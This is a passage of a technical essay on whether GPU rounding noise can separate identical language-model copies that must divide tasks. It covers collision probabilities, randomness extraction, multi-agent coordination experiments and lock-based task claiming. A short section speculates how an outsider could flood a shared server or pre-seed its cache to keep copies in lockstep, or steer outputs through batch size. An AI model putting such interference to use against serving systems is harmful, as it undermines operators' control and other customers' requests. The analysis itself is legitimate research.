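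The type of GPU is thus a fixed hidden label, unlike a coin flip, which can give a new result each time. If two copies, one on an A100 and one on an H100, choose the same task today, they will do so every time they receive that prompt under the same conditions. With three types of GPU and four copies, at least two copies run on the same type, so the label cannot distinguish all four. And because the label does not appear in the prompt, a copy cannot follow a rule such as "the copy on the A100 goes first", as it could if the prompt gave it a name.

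An operator can introduce chance by assigning requests to machines at random. If half the machines in a fleet have one type of GPU and half have another, two copies will run on different types about half the time. The randomness comes from the operator's software rather than from rounding, though differences in rounding between the two types may then make the copies' text differ.

Software can also distinguish otherwise identical copies. When Verma changed only the attention software within one serving program, the output text changed for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Two servers with identical GPUs could produce different texts if their operator updated only one of them.

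### Can an outsider control the noise?

Anyone who sends requests to a shared server can change how other people's requests are batched by varying the number, length and timing of their own. However, an outsider probably cannot write a prompt whose content pushes a copy towards a particular task, because the tokens in neighbouring requests had no effect in Cankaya's tests.

An outsider could stop the noise from separating copies by sending requests to the servers. A steady flood of requests might keep two servers at their maximum batch size, so that both copies ran with the same shapes at every step. If the server shares its cache among customers, an outsider who knew the copies' prompt could also send it first. Every copy would then read the prompt from the cache, including the first, which would otherwise have computed it. Both attacks are inferences from how the noise arises, and the studies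 discussed here did not test them.

Earlier traffic can affect a request through stored state, as *Same Request, Different Answer* showed with llama.cpp. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations and searches it for the one most similar to each new request. When the study ran its four-bit workload twice in a row, 31 of 80 episodes changed with this second cache on and 1 of 80 with it off. When it added another run between the two being compared, with prefix reuse disabled for the added run, 62 of 80 episodes changed with the second cache on and still only 1 with it off. The extra requests came from the study itself, but another customer's requests could alter the stored conversations in the same way.

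An attacker who wanted to steer a copy towards a chosen result would have to know which batch sizes flip the relevant token. In principle, a computer can work this out in advance. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B. Running it requires knowing the hardware, software and batch size. An outsider rarely knows a server's batch size, but the operator does and can also set it.

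## How often the noise would separate copies

Even if nobody interferes with the servers and each copy gets its own noise, two copies can still make the same choice. How often they separate depends on how evenly the noise spreads their choices. Noise that settles a near-tie the same way 99 times in 100, for example, would rarely separate them.

### From two copies to many

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a copy chooses task $k$. Under greedy decoding, this is the probability that the server happens to arrange the arithmetic in a way that leads the copy to task $k$. Two independent copies collide with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. For $N$ independent copies and $K$ tasks, Yuan and colleagues prove in *Theory of Scene* that the copies all choose different tasks with probability

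$$P_{\text{div}} = N!\, e_N(p) \;\le\; \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right), \qquad e_N(p) = \sum_{|S|=N}\;\prod_{k\in S} p_k.$$

Here $S$ is a set of $N$ different tasks, and $e_N$ is the sum, over all such sets, of the product of the probabilities of the tasks in each set. The factor $N!$ is the number of ways to assign one set of tasks to the copies. For two copies, the formula reduces to $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$.

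The customer-service agent chooses among four actions with probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. There are four ways to pick three of these actions, and the products of their probabilities add up to $e_3 \approx 0.023$. Multiplying by $3! = 6$, the number of ways to assign three actions to three copies, gives a 14 percent chance that three copies all act differently. If the noise can lead to only two actions, three copies cannot all differ, so $e_3$ is zero.

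The bound follows from Maclaurin's inequality, which implies that $e_N$ is largest when every task is equally likely. The second copy then avoids the first copy's task with probability $1 - 1/K$, the third avoids both with probability $1 - 2/K$, and so on. With eight tasks, the bound falls from 87.5 percent for two copies to 66 percent for three, 41 percent for four and 0.24 percent for eight. A large group can still make progress when some copies choose the same task. In Yuan and colleagues' test, a collision wastes the step only for the copies involved, so eight copies choosing each task with equal probability would take about three of the eight tasks in the first step.

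If two copies choose independently and evenly at random among the remaining tasks, they finish eight tasks in four steps with probability 0.27. With no limit on steps, they take 5.7 steps on average and finish within ten steps 98 percent of the time.

The figure of 0.27 also depends on both copies drawing from the same probabilities at every step. Their probabilities must match at the first step, when their inputs are equal, but can differ once the copies have separated. Suppose one copy has taken task 3 and the other task 6, and both can see who took which. They can then follow a rule such as "whoever took the earlier task on the list takes the first remaining task, and the other takes the last". If both follow it, they never collide again, and their chance of finishing in four steps rises to 7/8. Noise therefore needs to separate the copies only once, if they can see the result and use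 it.

### The first split in the Feynman answers

The 1,000 greedy answers that Thinking Machines collected about Richard Feynman provide real frequencies for these formulas. At the first split, 992 answers continued one way and 8 the other. Suppose that two copies choose between two tasks with those probabilities, and that their noise is independent. They collide with probability

$$0.992^2 + 0.008^2 = 0.984,$$

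so they separate 1.6 percent of the time. If they can try repeatedly under the same conditions, they need $1/0.0159$, or about 63, tries on average. Half of all pairs would still be together after 43 tries, and one pair in twenty after 187. Within ten tries, only 15 percent would have separated.

The estimate is rough because only eight answers took the rarer branch. If the answers were independent, the count would be consistent with a true frequency between about 0.35 and 1.6 percent, which puts the average number of tries between 32 and 145.

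The example also makes separation look more likely by using a token at which the answers split. All 1,000 answers were identical for the 102 tokens before it. If the copies had named their tasks at any of those tokens, no pair in the experiment would have separated.

Repeated tries also wouldn't normally happen under the same conditions. After a collision, the copies' prompt contains a new message, so the next choice has different logits and a different margin. The copies might be closer to a tie on their second try, or they might have a clear favourite on every try and never separate. The average of 63 tries illustrates a rate of 1.6 percent but does not predict how long a real pair would take.

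### Whole texts differ much more often

The complete answers paint a much more favourable picture. The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, so no text had a frequency above 7.8 percent. A collision probability can never exceed the largest single probability, because

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \Bigl(\max_k p_k\Bigr)\sum_k p_k = \max_k p_k.$$

Two answers drawn independently with these frequencies therefore match at most 7.8 percent of the time and differ at least 92.2 percent of the time. Ballestero and colleagues use a slightly different estimate of agreement, which excludes the chance of comparing an answer with itself. If response $r$ appears $m_r$ times among $n$ answers, their estimate is

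$$\sum_r \frac{m_r}{n}\cdot\frac{m_r-1}{n-1}.$$

With 1,000 answers the correction hardly matters, and the upper limit becomes 7.7 percent. It matters more in the paper's own experiment, which has 50 answers per question, because the uncorrected formula would give an agreement rate of 2 percent even if all 50 were different.

The later forks explain why two copies match much less often overall than at the first fork. If the forks were independent, the probability of a match would be the product of the probabilities that both copies take the same branch at each fork. The first fork contributes a factor of 0.984, while four later forks that each split evenly between two branches would contribute $1/2^4$, or about 6 percent.

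These forks help copies choose different tasks only if they change which task a copy names. If diverged copies chose differently as rarely as the commercial models in Foster's matching-pennies game, they would name different tasks in only about 3 to 6 percent of attempts, even though the noise would have changed nearly every text.

### How much randomness the split contains

Entropy measures the randomness in a choice without reference to any particular task. Shaltiel, in *An introduction to randomness extractors*, compares two versions of it, both in bits:

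$$H = \sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{1}{p_k}, \qquad H_\infty = \log_2\frac{1}{\max_k p_k}.$$

$H$ is Shannon entropy, the average surprise of the outcomes, and it describes the randomness per sample across many independent samples. $H_\infty$ is min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome and describes the worst case for a single sample. A fair coin has one bit of each, and a choice among eight equally likely tasks has three bits of each.

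At the first Feynman split, the two measures give

$$H = 0.992\log_2\frac{1}{0.992} + 0.008\log_2\frac{1}{0.008} \approx 0.067, \qquad H_\infty = \log_2\frac{1}{0.992} \approx 0.012.$$

Most of the Shannon entropy comes from the rare branch, which carries about seven bits of surprise but occurs only once in 125 answers. In the other 124, the copy gets the expected outcome, which provides almost no information that could distinguish it from other copies. Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome, so it is the better measure for copies that must choose now and may not get another chance.

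These values also limit how quickly anyone could turn the noise into fair random bits. Even a perfectly efficient method would need at least 45 such splits on average to produce three bits, enough to pick one of eight tasks evenly. The complete answers contain far more randomness. The most common one appeared 7.8 percent of the time, which gives a min-entropy of 3.7 bits, and 80 different texts can have at most 6.3 bits of Shannon entropy.

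### When copies share some of their noise

All these figures assume independent noise. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the servers arrange two copies' calculations in the same way, so that both get the same outcome. The rest of the time, let their outcomes be independent. The copies separate with probability

$$P_{\text{sep}} = (1-\rho)\Bigl(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Bigr).$$

The table applies this formula to the first Feynman split and, for comparison, to a perfectly even choice among eight tasks.

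| Probability of shared noise | Separation per try, Feynman split | Average tries | Separation per try, eight even tasks | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 63 | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 126 | 43.8% | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.16% | 630 | 8.8% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.016% | 6,300 | 0.9% | 114 |
| 1 | 0 | never | 0 | never |

Sharing reduces both rates by the same factor, so at $\rho = 1$ even a source that gives every copy a perfectly even choice never separates them. This agrees with the result of Fraigniaud and colleagues for parties that all share one source.

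The average numbers of tries also assume that each try brings a new chance of independent noise. But copies that share a batch, or run alone on two identical machines, tend to stay in that situation. Suppose half of all pairs always share their noise and the other half never do. The separation rate on the first try is still 0.8 percent, as in the table, but the pairs with independent noise separate after 63 tries on average and the rest never separate. An engineer who measured only the first try could not tell these cases apart, even though retrying solves the problem in only one of them.

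The Feynman counts leave the same question open. The eight answers with the rarer wording may have come from eight unrelated moments, or from one batch whose size changed the wording for all of them. In the second case, two copies sent at random times during the experiment would still separate 1.6 percent of the time, but two copies sent together would almost always give the same wording. A test of whether noise can separate copies would have to send them in pairs, as the real job would, and count how often the two differ.

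Copies can also separate more often than independent copies with equal probabilities would. If they run on different types of GPU, their probabilities $p_k^{(1)}$ and $p_k^{(2)}$ may differ. Yuan and colleagues measure that difference with the total variation distance,

$$\delta = 1 - \sum_k \min\bigl(p_k^{(1)}, p_k^{(2)}\bigr),$$

which is 0 when the copies have identical probabilities and 1 when they have no choice in common. They prove that two copies separate with probability at most $1 - (1-\delta)^2/K$, so separation can be certain only if $\delta = 1$.

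Suppose one GPU type favours the first option 992 to 8 and another favours the second by the same ratio. Then $\delta$ is 0.984, and independent copies on the two types separate 98.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for copies on matching machines with equally lopsided noise. The higher rate comes from a fixed difference between the machines. If both types favour the same option by that ratio, each retry has only a 1.6 percent chance of separating the copies.

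### Making a fair coin from a biased one

A badly biased source can still produce fair coin flips. *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann 1961, a reprint of a 1951 paper) gives the standard method. You toss the biased coin twice and record the first result if the two differ. If they match, you discard both and start again. If the probability of heads is $p$, heads then tails has probability $p(1-p)$, and tails then heads has probability $(1-p)p$. These are equal, so the recorded result is exactly fair, and you don't need to know $p$.

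The method is simple enough to implement in hardware. Chattopadhyay (2022), in *Recent Advances in Randomness Extraction*, reports that Intel's true random number generator uses it.

Von Neumann's method needs more trials per bit as the bias grows. A fair coin gives a mixed pair half the time, so one bit takes four tosses on average, which is the method's maximum efficiency of 25 percent. At the first Feynman split, a pair of trials is mixed with probability $2 \times 0.992 \times 0.008$, or 1.6 percent, so one fair bit takes an average of 63 pairs, or 126 trials. Each trial is a separate request that must generate 103 tokens to reach the split, so one bit requires about 13,000 tokens. Shaltiel notes that later methods approach the theoretical limit, which here would be about 15 trials per bit.

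Comparing whole texts takes less computation. A program could request two complete answers and record heads if the first comes earlier in alphabetical order, tails if it comes later, and nothing if they match. Two independent answers with the same probabilities are equally likely to come in either order, so this bit is also fair. Since the Feynman answers differ at least 92.2 percent of the time, each bit takes about 2.2 answers of 1,000 tokens on average. Removing the bias therefore takes a moderate amount of computation for long texts.

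The remaining conditions are harder to meet. Von Neumann's method needs the bias to stay the same for both trials in a pair. Suppose the rare outcome has a probability of 0.8 percent on a quiet server and 5 percent on a busy one, and that the first trial of every pair falls in the quiet period and the second in the busy one. The rare outcome then occurs only on the first trial in 0.76 percent of pairs and only on the second in 4.96 percent. The supposedly fair coin therefore lands the same way 87 percent of the time, and two independent copies that use it separate on only 23 percent of flips. Which outcome is more likely can also change, as in the example from Yuan, Li and colleagues, where "know" was the more likely word in one run and "have" in another.

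The tosses must also be independent. Von Neumann thought that, with a real coin, independence was easier to achieve than a probability of exactly one half. Independence may be harder to achieve with requests to a model server, because the load at one moment resembles the load a moment later. If the rare outcome comes in runs that last ten trials on average, the first mixed pair is more likely to contain the start of a run than its end, and the recorded bit has the same value about two thirds of the time.

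On an idle server the trials may all be identical. Edsger Dijkstra considers the equivalent case, a coin that always lands on the same face, in *Fair gambling with a biased coin*. Only one sequence of tosses is then possible, so no procedure that depends on the tosses alone can have two outcomes. Von Neumann's method would discard every pair and never produce a result.

Finally, the copies' tosses must be independent of each other. If two copies share all their noise, they record the same tosses, discard the same pairs and get the same bit every time, even though each copy's bits would pass any test of fairness on their own.

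Von Neumann had doubts about rounding as a source of randomness. He analysed the sequence of numbers generated by $x_{i+1} = 4x_i(1-x_i)$. Each step roughly doubles any earlier error, so after about 33 steps the first rounding error has grown by a factor of about $10^{10}$. From then on, a statistical test of the sequence is a test of the rounding errors, and von Neumann concluded that one could prove nothing about them. Engineers now know far more about how a GPU rounds, but they can't work out the missing probabilities from this alone, because those depend on the traffic.

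### What extraction needs from a weaker source

Computer scientists have studied sources that break von Neumann's conditions. Santha and Vazirani, in *Generating quasi-random sequences from semi-random sources* (1986), model physical noise, such as that of an electronic component called a Zener diode. In Shaltiel's version of their definition, each bit $X_i$ may depend on all the bits before it, as long as some uncertainty remains:

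$$p_0 \le \Pr[X_i = 1 \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}] \le 1 - p_0.$$

Suppose $p_0$ is 1/4 and the first toss is fair. After heads, the source gives tails with probability 1/4, and after tails, it gives heads with probability 3/4. Heads then tails has probability 1/8, while tails then heads has probability 3/8, so von Neumann's coin lands tails three times out of four. Santha and Vazirani showed that no fixed function, von Neumann's or any other, can extract even one nearly fair bit from every source of this kind.

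Numerical noise may not qualify as such a source. The definition requires $p_0$ to be greater than zero, so every trial must remain somewhat uncertain given all the earlier ones. A trial has no uncertainty left when the margin is wide or the server is idle.

A guarantee of high min-entropy is not enough either, as Shaltiel and Chattopadhyay both show. Any function that turns $n$ bits into one must give the same result for at least half of the $2^n$ possible inputs. A source that picks uniformly among those inputs has at least $n-1$ bits of min-entropy, almost the maximum, yet the function's output never changes.

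Extraction therefore needs something besides entropy, such as a known structure. Shaltiel describes bit-fixing sources, in which some bits are fair and independent and the rest are constants. Checking whether the number of ones is odd gives a fair bit, even without knowing which bits are fair. The same parity rule helps with noise whose bias changes, if the trials are independent. If each trial has a 0.8 percent chance of the rare outcome, the probability that the number of rare outcomes is odd after 243 trials is between 49 and 50 percent. Adding trials with no noise doesn't change how close the parity is to a fair bit.

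Another option is a seeded extractor, which combines the weak source with a short, independent string of truly random bits called a seed. The output of a strong extractor stays close to uniform even for someone who knows the seed, so two copies with independent noise could use the same one. The shared seed can help turn each copy's private noise into an even choice, but it cannot separate the copies without that noise.

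For example, both copies could run their complete answers through the same randomly chosen hash function, which turns a text into a number from one to eight. Two different answers would give the same number one time in eight. If the answers varied like those about Feynman, the copies would choose different tasks at least $0.922 \times 7/8$, or 81 percent, of the time, close to the 87.5 percent that perfect coins would give. But each copy would have to run a program on its own text, and a system that can run programs can usually supply private random numbers directly.

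Chattopadhyay also describes extractors that need no seed because they combine several independent weak sources. A copy might compare answers from two unrelated servers. But if its twin queried the same servers at the same time, both copies could get the same well-mixed bits.

Chattopadhyay discusses a tool for that problem called a correlation breaker. It takes two random strings that may depend on each other in any way, and uses extra randomness from an independent source to make one output look uniform even to someone who has seen the other. This is impossible if the strings may be equal and everything else is the same, so the working versions give each string different "advice", which can be as short as one bit. Identical copies could use this bit as a name, and two copies with different names could divide the tasks without any noise.

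## What identical copies do when they must divide work

Calculations of this kind depend on how often a copy chooses each task, which only an experiment can measure for a real job. Few experiments isolate numerical noise, because researchers who study how language models divide work usually sample above temperature 0 or give each agent a name. Either can make copies diverge without any rounding error.

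### Two copies at temperature 0

Yuan and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In an appendix, they extend the tabletop experiment to drones surveying areas and household robots searching places. The rules stay the same, with eight targets, ten steps and no messages. Both agents run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a vLLM server with four H100 GPUs.

Each agent has instructions to work out a common order for the targets and take a share of the list according to its role. Only the role changes between versions of the experiment. In one version, the two agents get identical descriptions. In the others, they are named A0 and A1, or Leader and Follower, in their prompts. Each entry in the table covers 150 episodes, 50 in each scenario. The first number is the share of episodes in which the pair took all eight targets, and the second is the share of steps in which it took none.

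| Temperature | Identical descriptions | A0 and A1 | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% / 80.5% | 92.7% / 24.4% | 100% / 9.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% / 53.1% | 99.3% / 19.5% | 99.3% / 15.4% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% / 51.5% | 99.3% / 20.4% | 99.3% / 15.1% |

With identical descriptions at temperature 0, one pair in 150 succeeded. Sampling raised the success rate to about 12 percent, far below the 98 percent that two copies would reach by choosing uniformly at random among the remaining targets. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made no measurable difference.

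### Separation without sampling

If two copies always acted identically, they would never take a target, because they would either collide or both wait. But at temperature 0, pairs took at least one target in 19.5 percent of steps, or about two steps per episode. The copies acted differently in those steps even though this setting involves no random sampling.

Yuan and colleagues do not say why. They also do not print the prompt for the version without roles, so the copies may have received slightly different prompts, for example because of a label in the list of past moves. Such a difference cannot be the whole explanation, because a scenario has the same targets in every episode. If equal prompts always produced equal replies, all 50 episodes of a scenario would follow the same course even with such a difference, and the total number of successes in 150 episodes could only be 0, 50, 100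 or 150. One success in 150 means that one episode departed from its 49 repeats. The 139 successes with the labels A0 and A1 are not a multiple of 50 either.

So something other than the prompt and the sampler varied between repeats, most likely numerical noise. Each agent writes a few sentences about the scene and its plan before it names a target, so rounding could change a token before then. Occasional faults in the test program could have had a similar effect. A rerun with deterministic inference would help identify the cause. If the prompts are identical and noise is the only cause, the pairs should take nothing in that rerun.

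The 19.5 percent figure includes steps after the copies first acted differently. From then on, their prompts contain different histories, so their choices can differ without further noise. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often noise separates copies that are still acting identically. Many pairs must also have collided again after separating. If every pair had instead taken a target in every step from its first split on, a 4 percent chance of a first split per step would have given the same average. But more than 11 percent of pairs would then have split by the third step, early enough to finish even at one target per step, and only 0.7 percent finished.

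The spread between episodes also suggests that the steps were not independent. Yuan and colleagues report a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the share of wasted steps, compared with about 1.0 if every step had the same independent chance of success. Some episodes seem to have had several productive steps and others none, although differences between the three scenarios could explain part of this.

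Results were similar in a version with mixed targets, where four of the eight need both agents at once and the other four need exactly one. Lockstep helps with the joint targets, and when all eight were joint, identical copies at temperature 0 succeeded every time without wasting a step. In the mixed version, copies in perfect lockstep would take the four joint targets and then waste the remaining six steps, or 60 percent of the total. The actual share of wasted steps was 48.9 percent, so the copies separated in roughly one of those six steps. Twelve of the 150 pairs finished.

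If noise was the cause, then, it separated copies often enough to be visible but far too rarely to get the work done.

### One bit and a rule for using it

At temperature 0, the labels Leader and Follower raised the success rate from 0.7 to 100 percent. The labels A0 and A1 carry the same single bit of information, but with them the success rate was only 92.7 percent and more steps were wasted. Sampling raised the success rate for A0 and A1 to 99.3 percent. For Leader and Follower, it only increased the share of wasted steps, from 9.3 to about 15 percent.

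Labelled agents also need a rule for using their labels to divide the work. In the original tabletop test, which used a plainer prompt, pairs labelled Leader and Follower completed no episodes at temperature 0, the same result as pairs without labels. The agents had no rule for which balls the leader should take, so both reached for the same one.

In the paper's main comparison, all the agents had labels and sampled at temperature 0.7. When the agents were told to choose the single most useful action, 40.7 percent of pairs took all the targets. This rose to 72.7 percent when each agent was told to predict the other's move and respond to it, and to 99.3 percent when the agents were given the rule for dividing the list by role.

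The agents' predictions of each other's targets were right only about 30 percent of the time, and seeing the other agent's earlier moves did not improve them. Copies that avoid the target they expect their twin to take could hardly predict more accurately, because the twin avoids that target too. A wrong prediction can still help if it leads the two agents to different targets.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated the total variation distance between the two agents' first choices at 0.31 under the plain instruction and 0.78 under the rule. Even 0.78 leaves some overlap, so the first step could still fail. The agents recovered because a wasted step changed what they saw next and they had time to try again.

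Other differences between the prompts worked nearly as well as a role. Reversing the list of targets for one agent raised the plain instruction's success rate from 40.7 to 94.7 percent, because each agent tended to take the target at the top of its own list. Pairing an agent that had the plain instruction with one that had to predict its partner gave a success rate of 97.3 percent, higher than either kind of agent achieved with a copy of itself.

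A reversed list separates the agents even where they should agree. On targets that need both agents at once, it reduced success under the plain instruction from 96.7 percent to zero. Random noise has the same drawback because it acts the same way whether the copies should share a target or split up. A role can work for both kinds of target. If both agents know the order of the list, they can take the first joint target together and split the others between them.

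### Rewarding copies for different answers

Ballestero and colleagues tested copies with no labels. Their naming game covered twelve categories, with 301 people and 50 independent replies from each of 16 models for every question. Without any reward, copies agreed 58 percent of the time and people 14 percent. When matching answers were rewarded, copies agreed 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. When different answers were rewarded, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time and people 3.5 percent.

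The models clearly responded to the reward, but they all ran at their default temperatures, between 0.5 and 1, so sampling already gave each copy its own source of randomness. The experiment therefore measures how well copies separate with sampling and rounding noise together, and most of the variation probably comes from sampling.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they still picked matching answers. When rewarded for differing, they mostly looked for obscure answers. This is a sensible strategy for one player, but every copy follows it. Across all the models, Q made up 33 percent of the letters chosen, September 30 percent of the months and teal 27 percent of the colours. Among people, no letter made up more than about 7 percent of the letters chosen.

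Two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time when rewarded for differing, about as often as with no reward. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 65 percent of the time with no reward, but only 11 percent when rewarded for differing. On average, reasoning models were better at differing than other models, whereas reasoning made the choices in Foster's experiments less varied. This may be because Foster's models had only two options, neither of them obscure, while a model that thinks for longer about cities can come up with more of them.

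Ballestero and colleagues then repeated the test on ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures that each allowed. Copies agreed significantly more often at the lowest temperature in all three conditions. They agreed less often at the highest, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The lowest temperature comes closer to isolating numerical noise because it removes most or all of the randomness from sampling. The remaining noise did not cause enough divergence to replace what sampling had produced.

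In another variation, each model was told that the other player was an identical copy. When rewarded for differing, the models agreed 2 percentage points less often, with a standard error of 2.4, so there was no clear effect overall, though models without reasoning improved significantly. The reasoning models wrote longer arguments and mentioned randomizing more often, but knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't give a model a way to choose differently from it.

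Changing the procedure helped more. When models were prompted to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12 percent. Agreement was only 4 percent, about the human level, between answers from this procedure and answers to the ordinary question, but the two players then had different instructions and so were no longer identical. Pairs of different models answering the ordinary question agreed 9 percent of the time.

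Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy can even worsen coordination when the two need a shared convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a lamp, and the other must guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but the players have not agreed on what the lamp means. The first player can instead reveal the animal for a guaranteed total of 5 points. GPT-5.2 chose this safe option about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt said the partner was an identical instance, it did so only about 5 percent of the time, and otherwise turned on the lamp whichever animal it saw.

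The instances of GPT-5.2 behaved as if a twin would find the same signal natural, but they had no consistent idea of which signal that was. The game does not isolate the effect of numerical noise, because the two players had different roles and Hayler and colleagues estimated the choices from 100 repeated replies. It does show that a copy's beliefs about its twin are a less reliable way to coordinate than a rule.

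### Five copies and five forks

When more than two copies compete for the same resources, they can all end up blocked. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested this with the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, they are in deadlock, because each is waiting for a fork that a neighbour holds.

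All five philosophers in an episode ran the same model and acted at the same moment. At each of up to 30 steps, they could pick up a fork, put their forks down or wait. Without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent, Grok 4.1 in 70 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 percent. Philosophers that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13 percent, a lower rate than any of the models. With 20 or 30 episodes per model, however, the gap between GPT-5.2 and random play is too small to be conclusive.

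Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules around Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often.

| Condition | Deadlocked episodes | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt, rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| Default prompt | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
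| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait for a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Odd and even philosophers start on opposite sides | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers, default prompt | 10% | 1.11 |

The odd-even rule was the most productive remedy at a table of five. Even-numbered philosophers pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so the five can't all end up holding the fork on the same side. Advising the philosophers to wait at times relies more on chance. It prevents deadlock if they wait at different moments, but they eat less because they do nothing on some steps.

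A single round of messages did not help because all the philosophers announced their plans at once and then acted. With three rounds, they could read their neighbours' plans and revise their own. Messages alone would not make copies in perfect lockstep diverge, because they would all send the same message in every round. In this experiment, the philosophers had names and sampled their replies, and either could introduce a small difference for later rounds to build on. Deadlock was rarer at larger tables because it requires every philosopher to be waiting for a neighbour.

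The experiment does not isolate numerical noise, because of the names and the sampling at each provider's default temperature. But in two rows of the table, sampling must have varied the wording of the replies without affecting the result. With the minimal prompt, Gemini's philosophers ate no meals in 20 episodes, and with the rule for odd and even numbers, the number of meals was the same in all 20. Rounding noise changes tokens far less often than sampling does, so it would be even less likely to break a deadlock like the one under the minimal prompt.

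*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11. Each agent had to choose one of two colours and avoid the colours of its neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch to avoid a conflict, they switch together and still conflict. A ring with an odd number of agents always has at least one conflict, so *LoopBench* scored each group by how close it stayed to that minimum, from 0 for no improvement on the start to 100 for a perfect run.

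OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored between 58 and 73, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scored between 1 and 4. Agents that chose colours at random scored between 50 and 69. All the models sampled at temperature 1.0, so GPT-4.1 Nano stayed in the loop despite a new random draw for every token.

The o3 agents kept private notes between steps, and some added a rule to wait before switching. The rule works only if some agents follow it and others do not. In one run with five agents, three held their colours and two kept switching, which ended the loop. If all five had adopted the rule at the same step and followed it in the same way, they would have waited and then switched together.

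GPT-5.1 found a more dependable solution. Each agent's prompt contained its number in the ring, and one agent wrote in its notes that the agent with the lowest number should switch and the others should stay. The smaller model o3-mini failed on its own, but it escaped the loop in two of three trials when Parsaee and colleagues gave it o3's notes.

### Claiming tasks with a lock

Engineers who run many agents on one job usually let them choose tasks freely but ensure that only one agent can take each task, rather than relying on the agents to choose differently. In February 2026 Anthropic described a project of this kind, in which several instances of its model Claude worked in parallel to build a C compiler. Willison (2026) names Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as the author of the account. An unofficial summary, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), reports 16 instances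 of Claude Opus 4.6, nearly 2,000 sessions and 100,000 lines of code.

Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, with its own copy of the code. The agents exchanged work through a shared repository managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Another unofficial summary, *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)*, says that no manager assigned tasks and that each agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem. Similar agents following this policy will often choose the same task.

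Before starting a task, an agent had to claim it by writing a small text file, called a lock, into a folder of current tasks. One such file might be named after the part of the compiler that handles "if" statements. If two agents chose the same task, the lock kept them from both working on it.

1. Both agents write a lock file with the same name in their own copies of the repository and try to send it to the shared one.
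2. The shared repository accepts one update at a time, so one agent gets there first, perhaps by a few milliseconds.
3. The second agent's update conflicts with the first, and Git reports the conflict to the second agent.
4. The second agent now knows that somebody else has the task and picks a different one.

The lockstep argument assumes that identical actions get the same response from the environment. That assumption fails when the agents compete for a lock. Both may try to take it for the same reasons, but one receives a success message and the other a failure message, so their inputs differ from then on.

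Blanchard and Guerraoui describe this order of events as a source of difference weaker than random bits. It is enough here because the timing doesn't have to be random. The work would still be divided if the repository handled the same machine's update first every time. It would also be divided if the copies used greedy decoding on a server with no numerical noise, provided that the repository handled one of their updates before the other.

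If the experiment by Yuan and colleagues had used a lock, so that the first request for a contested target succeeded, even copies that always made the same choice would have taken one target per step and finished in eight steps, within the limit of ten. It would not have mattered which copy won, and neither would have needed a role.

The claim has to be atomic, meaning that an agent checks whether a task is free and takes it in one indivisible action. Otherwise both agents could look in the folder, find no lock and start work. According to course slides from UT Austin, any atomic claim will work as long as the agents also keep their files separate. The course uses the folder-creation command, which fails if the folder already exists.

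If two users add a file with the same name and the same contents, Git reports no conflict when it merges their work. Two copies in lockstep could therefore write the same words into the same lock file, and each might then act as if it had the task. In the version of Anthropic's design on the UT Austin slides, the lock file includes the agent's name, so the contents differ and Git reports a conflict.

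Locks can also cause deadlock, as they do for the philosophers. A fork is in effect a lock on a shared resource, and *DPBench* already gives a contested fork to the philosopher with the lowest number. Deadlock still occurs because each philosopher needs two forks and holds on to the first. Agents that claim one task at a time avoid this, but agents that must lock several files for one task need a rule about which to lock first.

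A lock also doesn't help when the job has no separate parts to claim. The compiler had to be able to compile the Linux operating system, and agents that all attempt this are likely to run into the same bug. If one agent claims the bug, the others have nothing to do, but if they all fix it, their changes may conflict. *Truth or Dare*, a review of the project by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes Linux compilation as a bottleneck and reports frequent conflicts between the agents' changes across the project as a whole.

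Anthropic solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to split up the job. It built a test program that compiled some of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the bug was probably in the new compiler's files, and repeating the test with smaller groups of those files narrowed it down. Agents could then work on different bugs by taking different groups. According to the UT Austin slides, the search must also test files in pairs, because two files can each work alone and still fail together.

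## Engineering that removes the noise

Agents that claim tasks with a lock do not need numerical noise, and most people who run model servers would rather not have it. Since September 2025, engineers have built several systems that remove it. Identical copies running on these systems lose the accidental differences that sometimes separated them.

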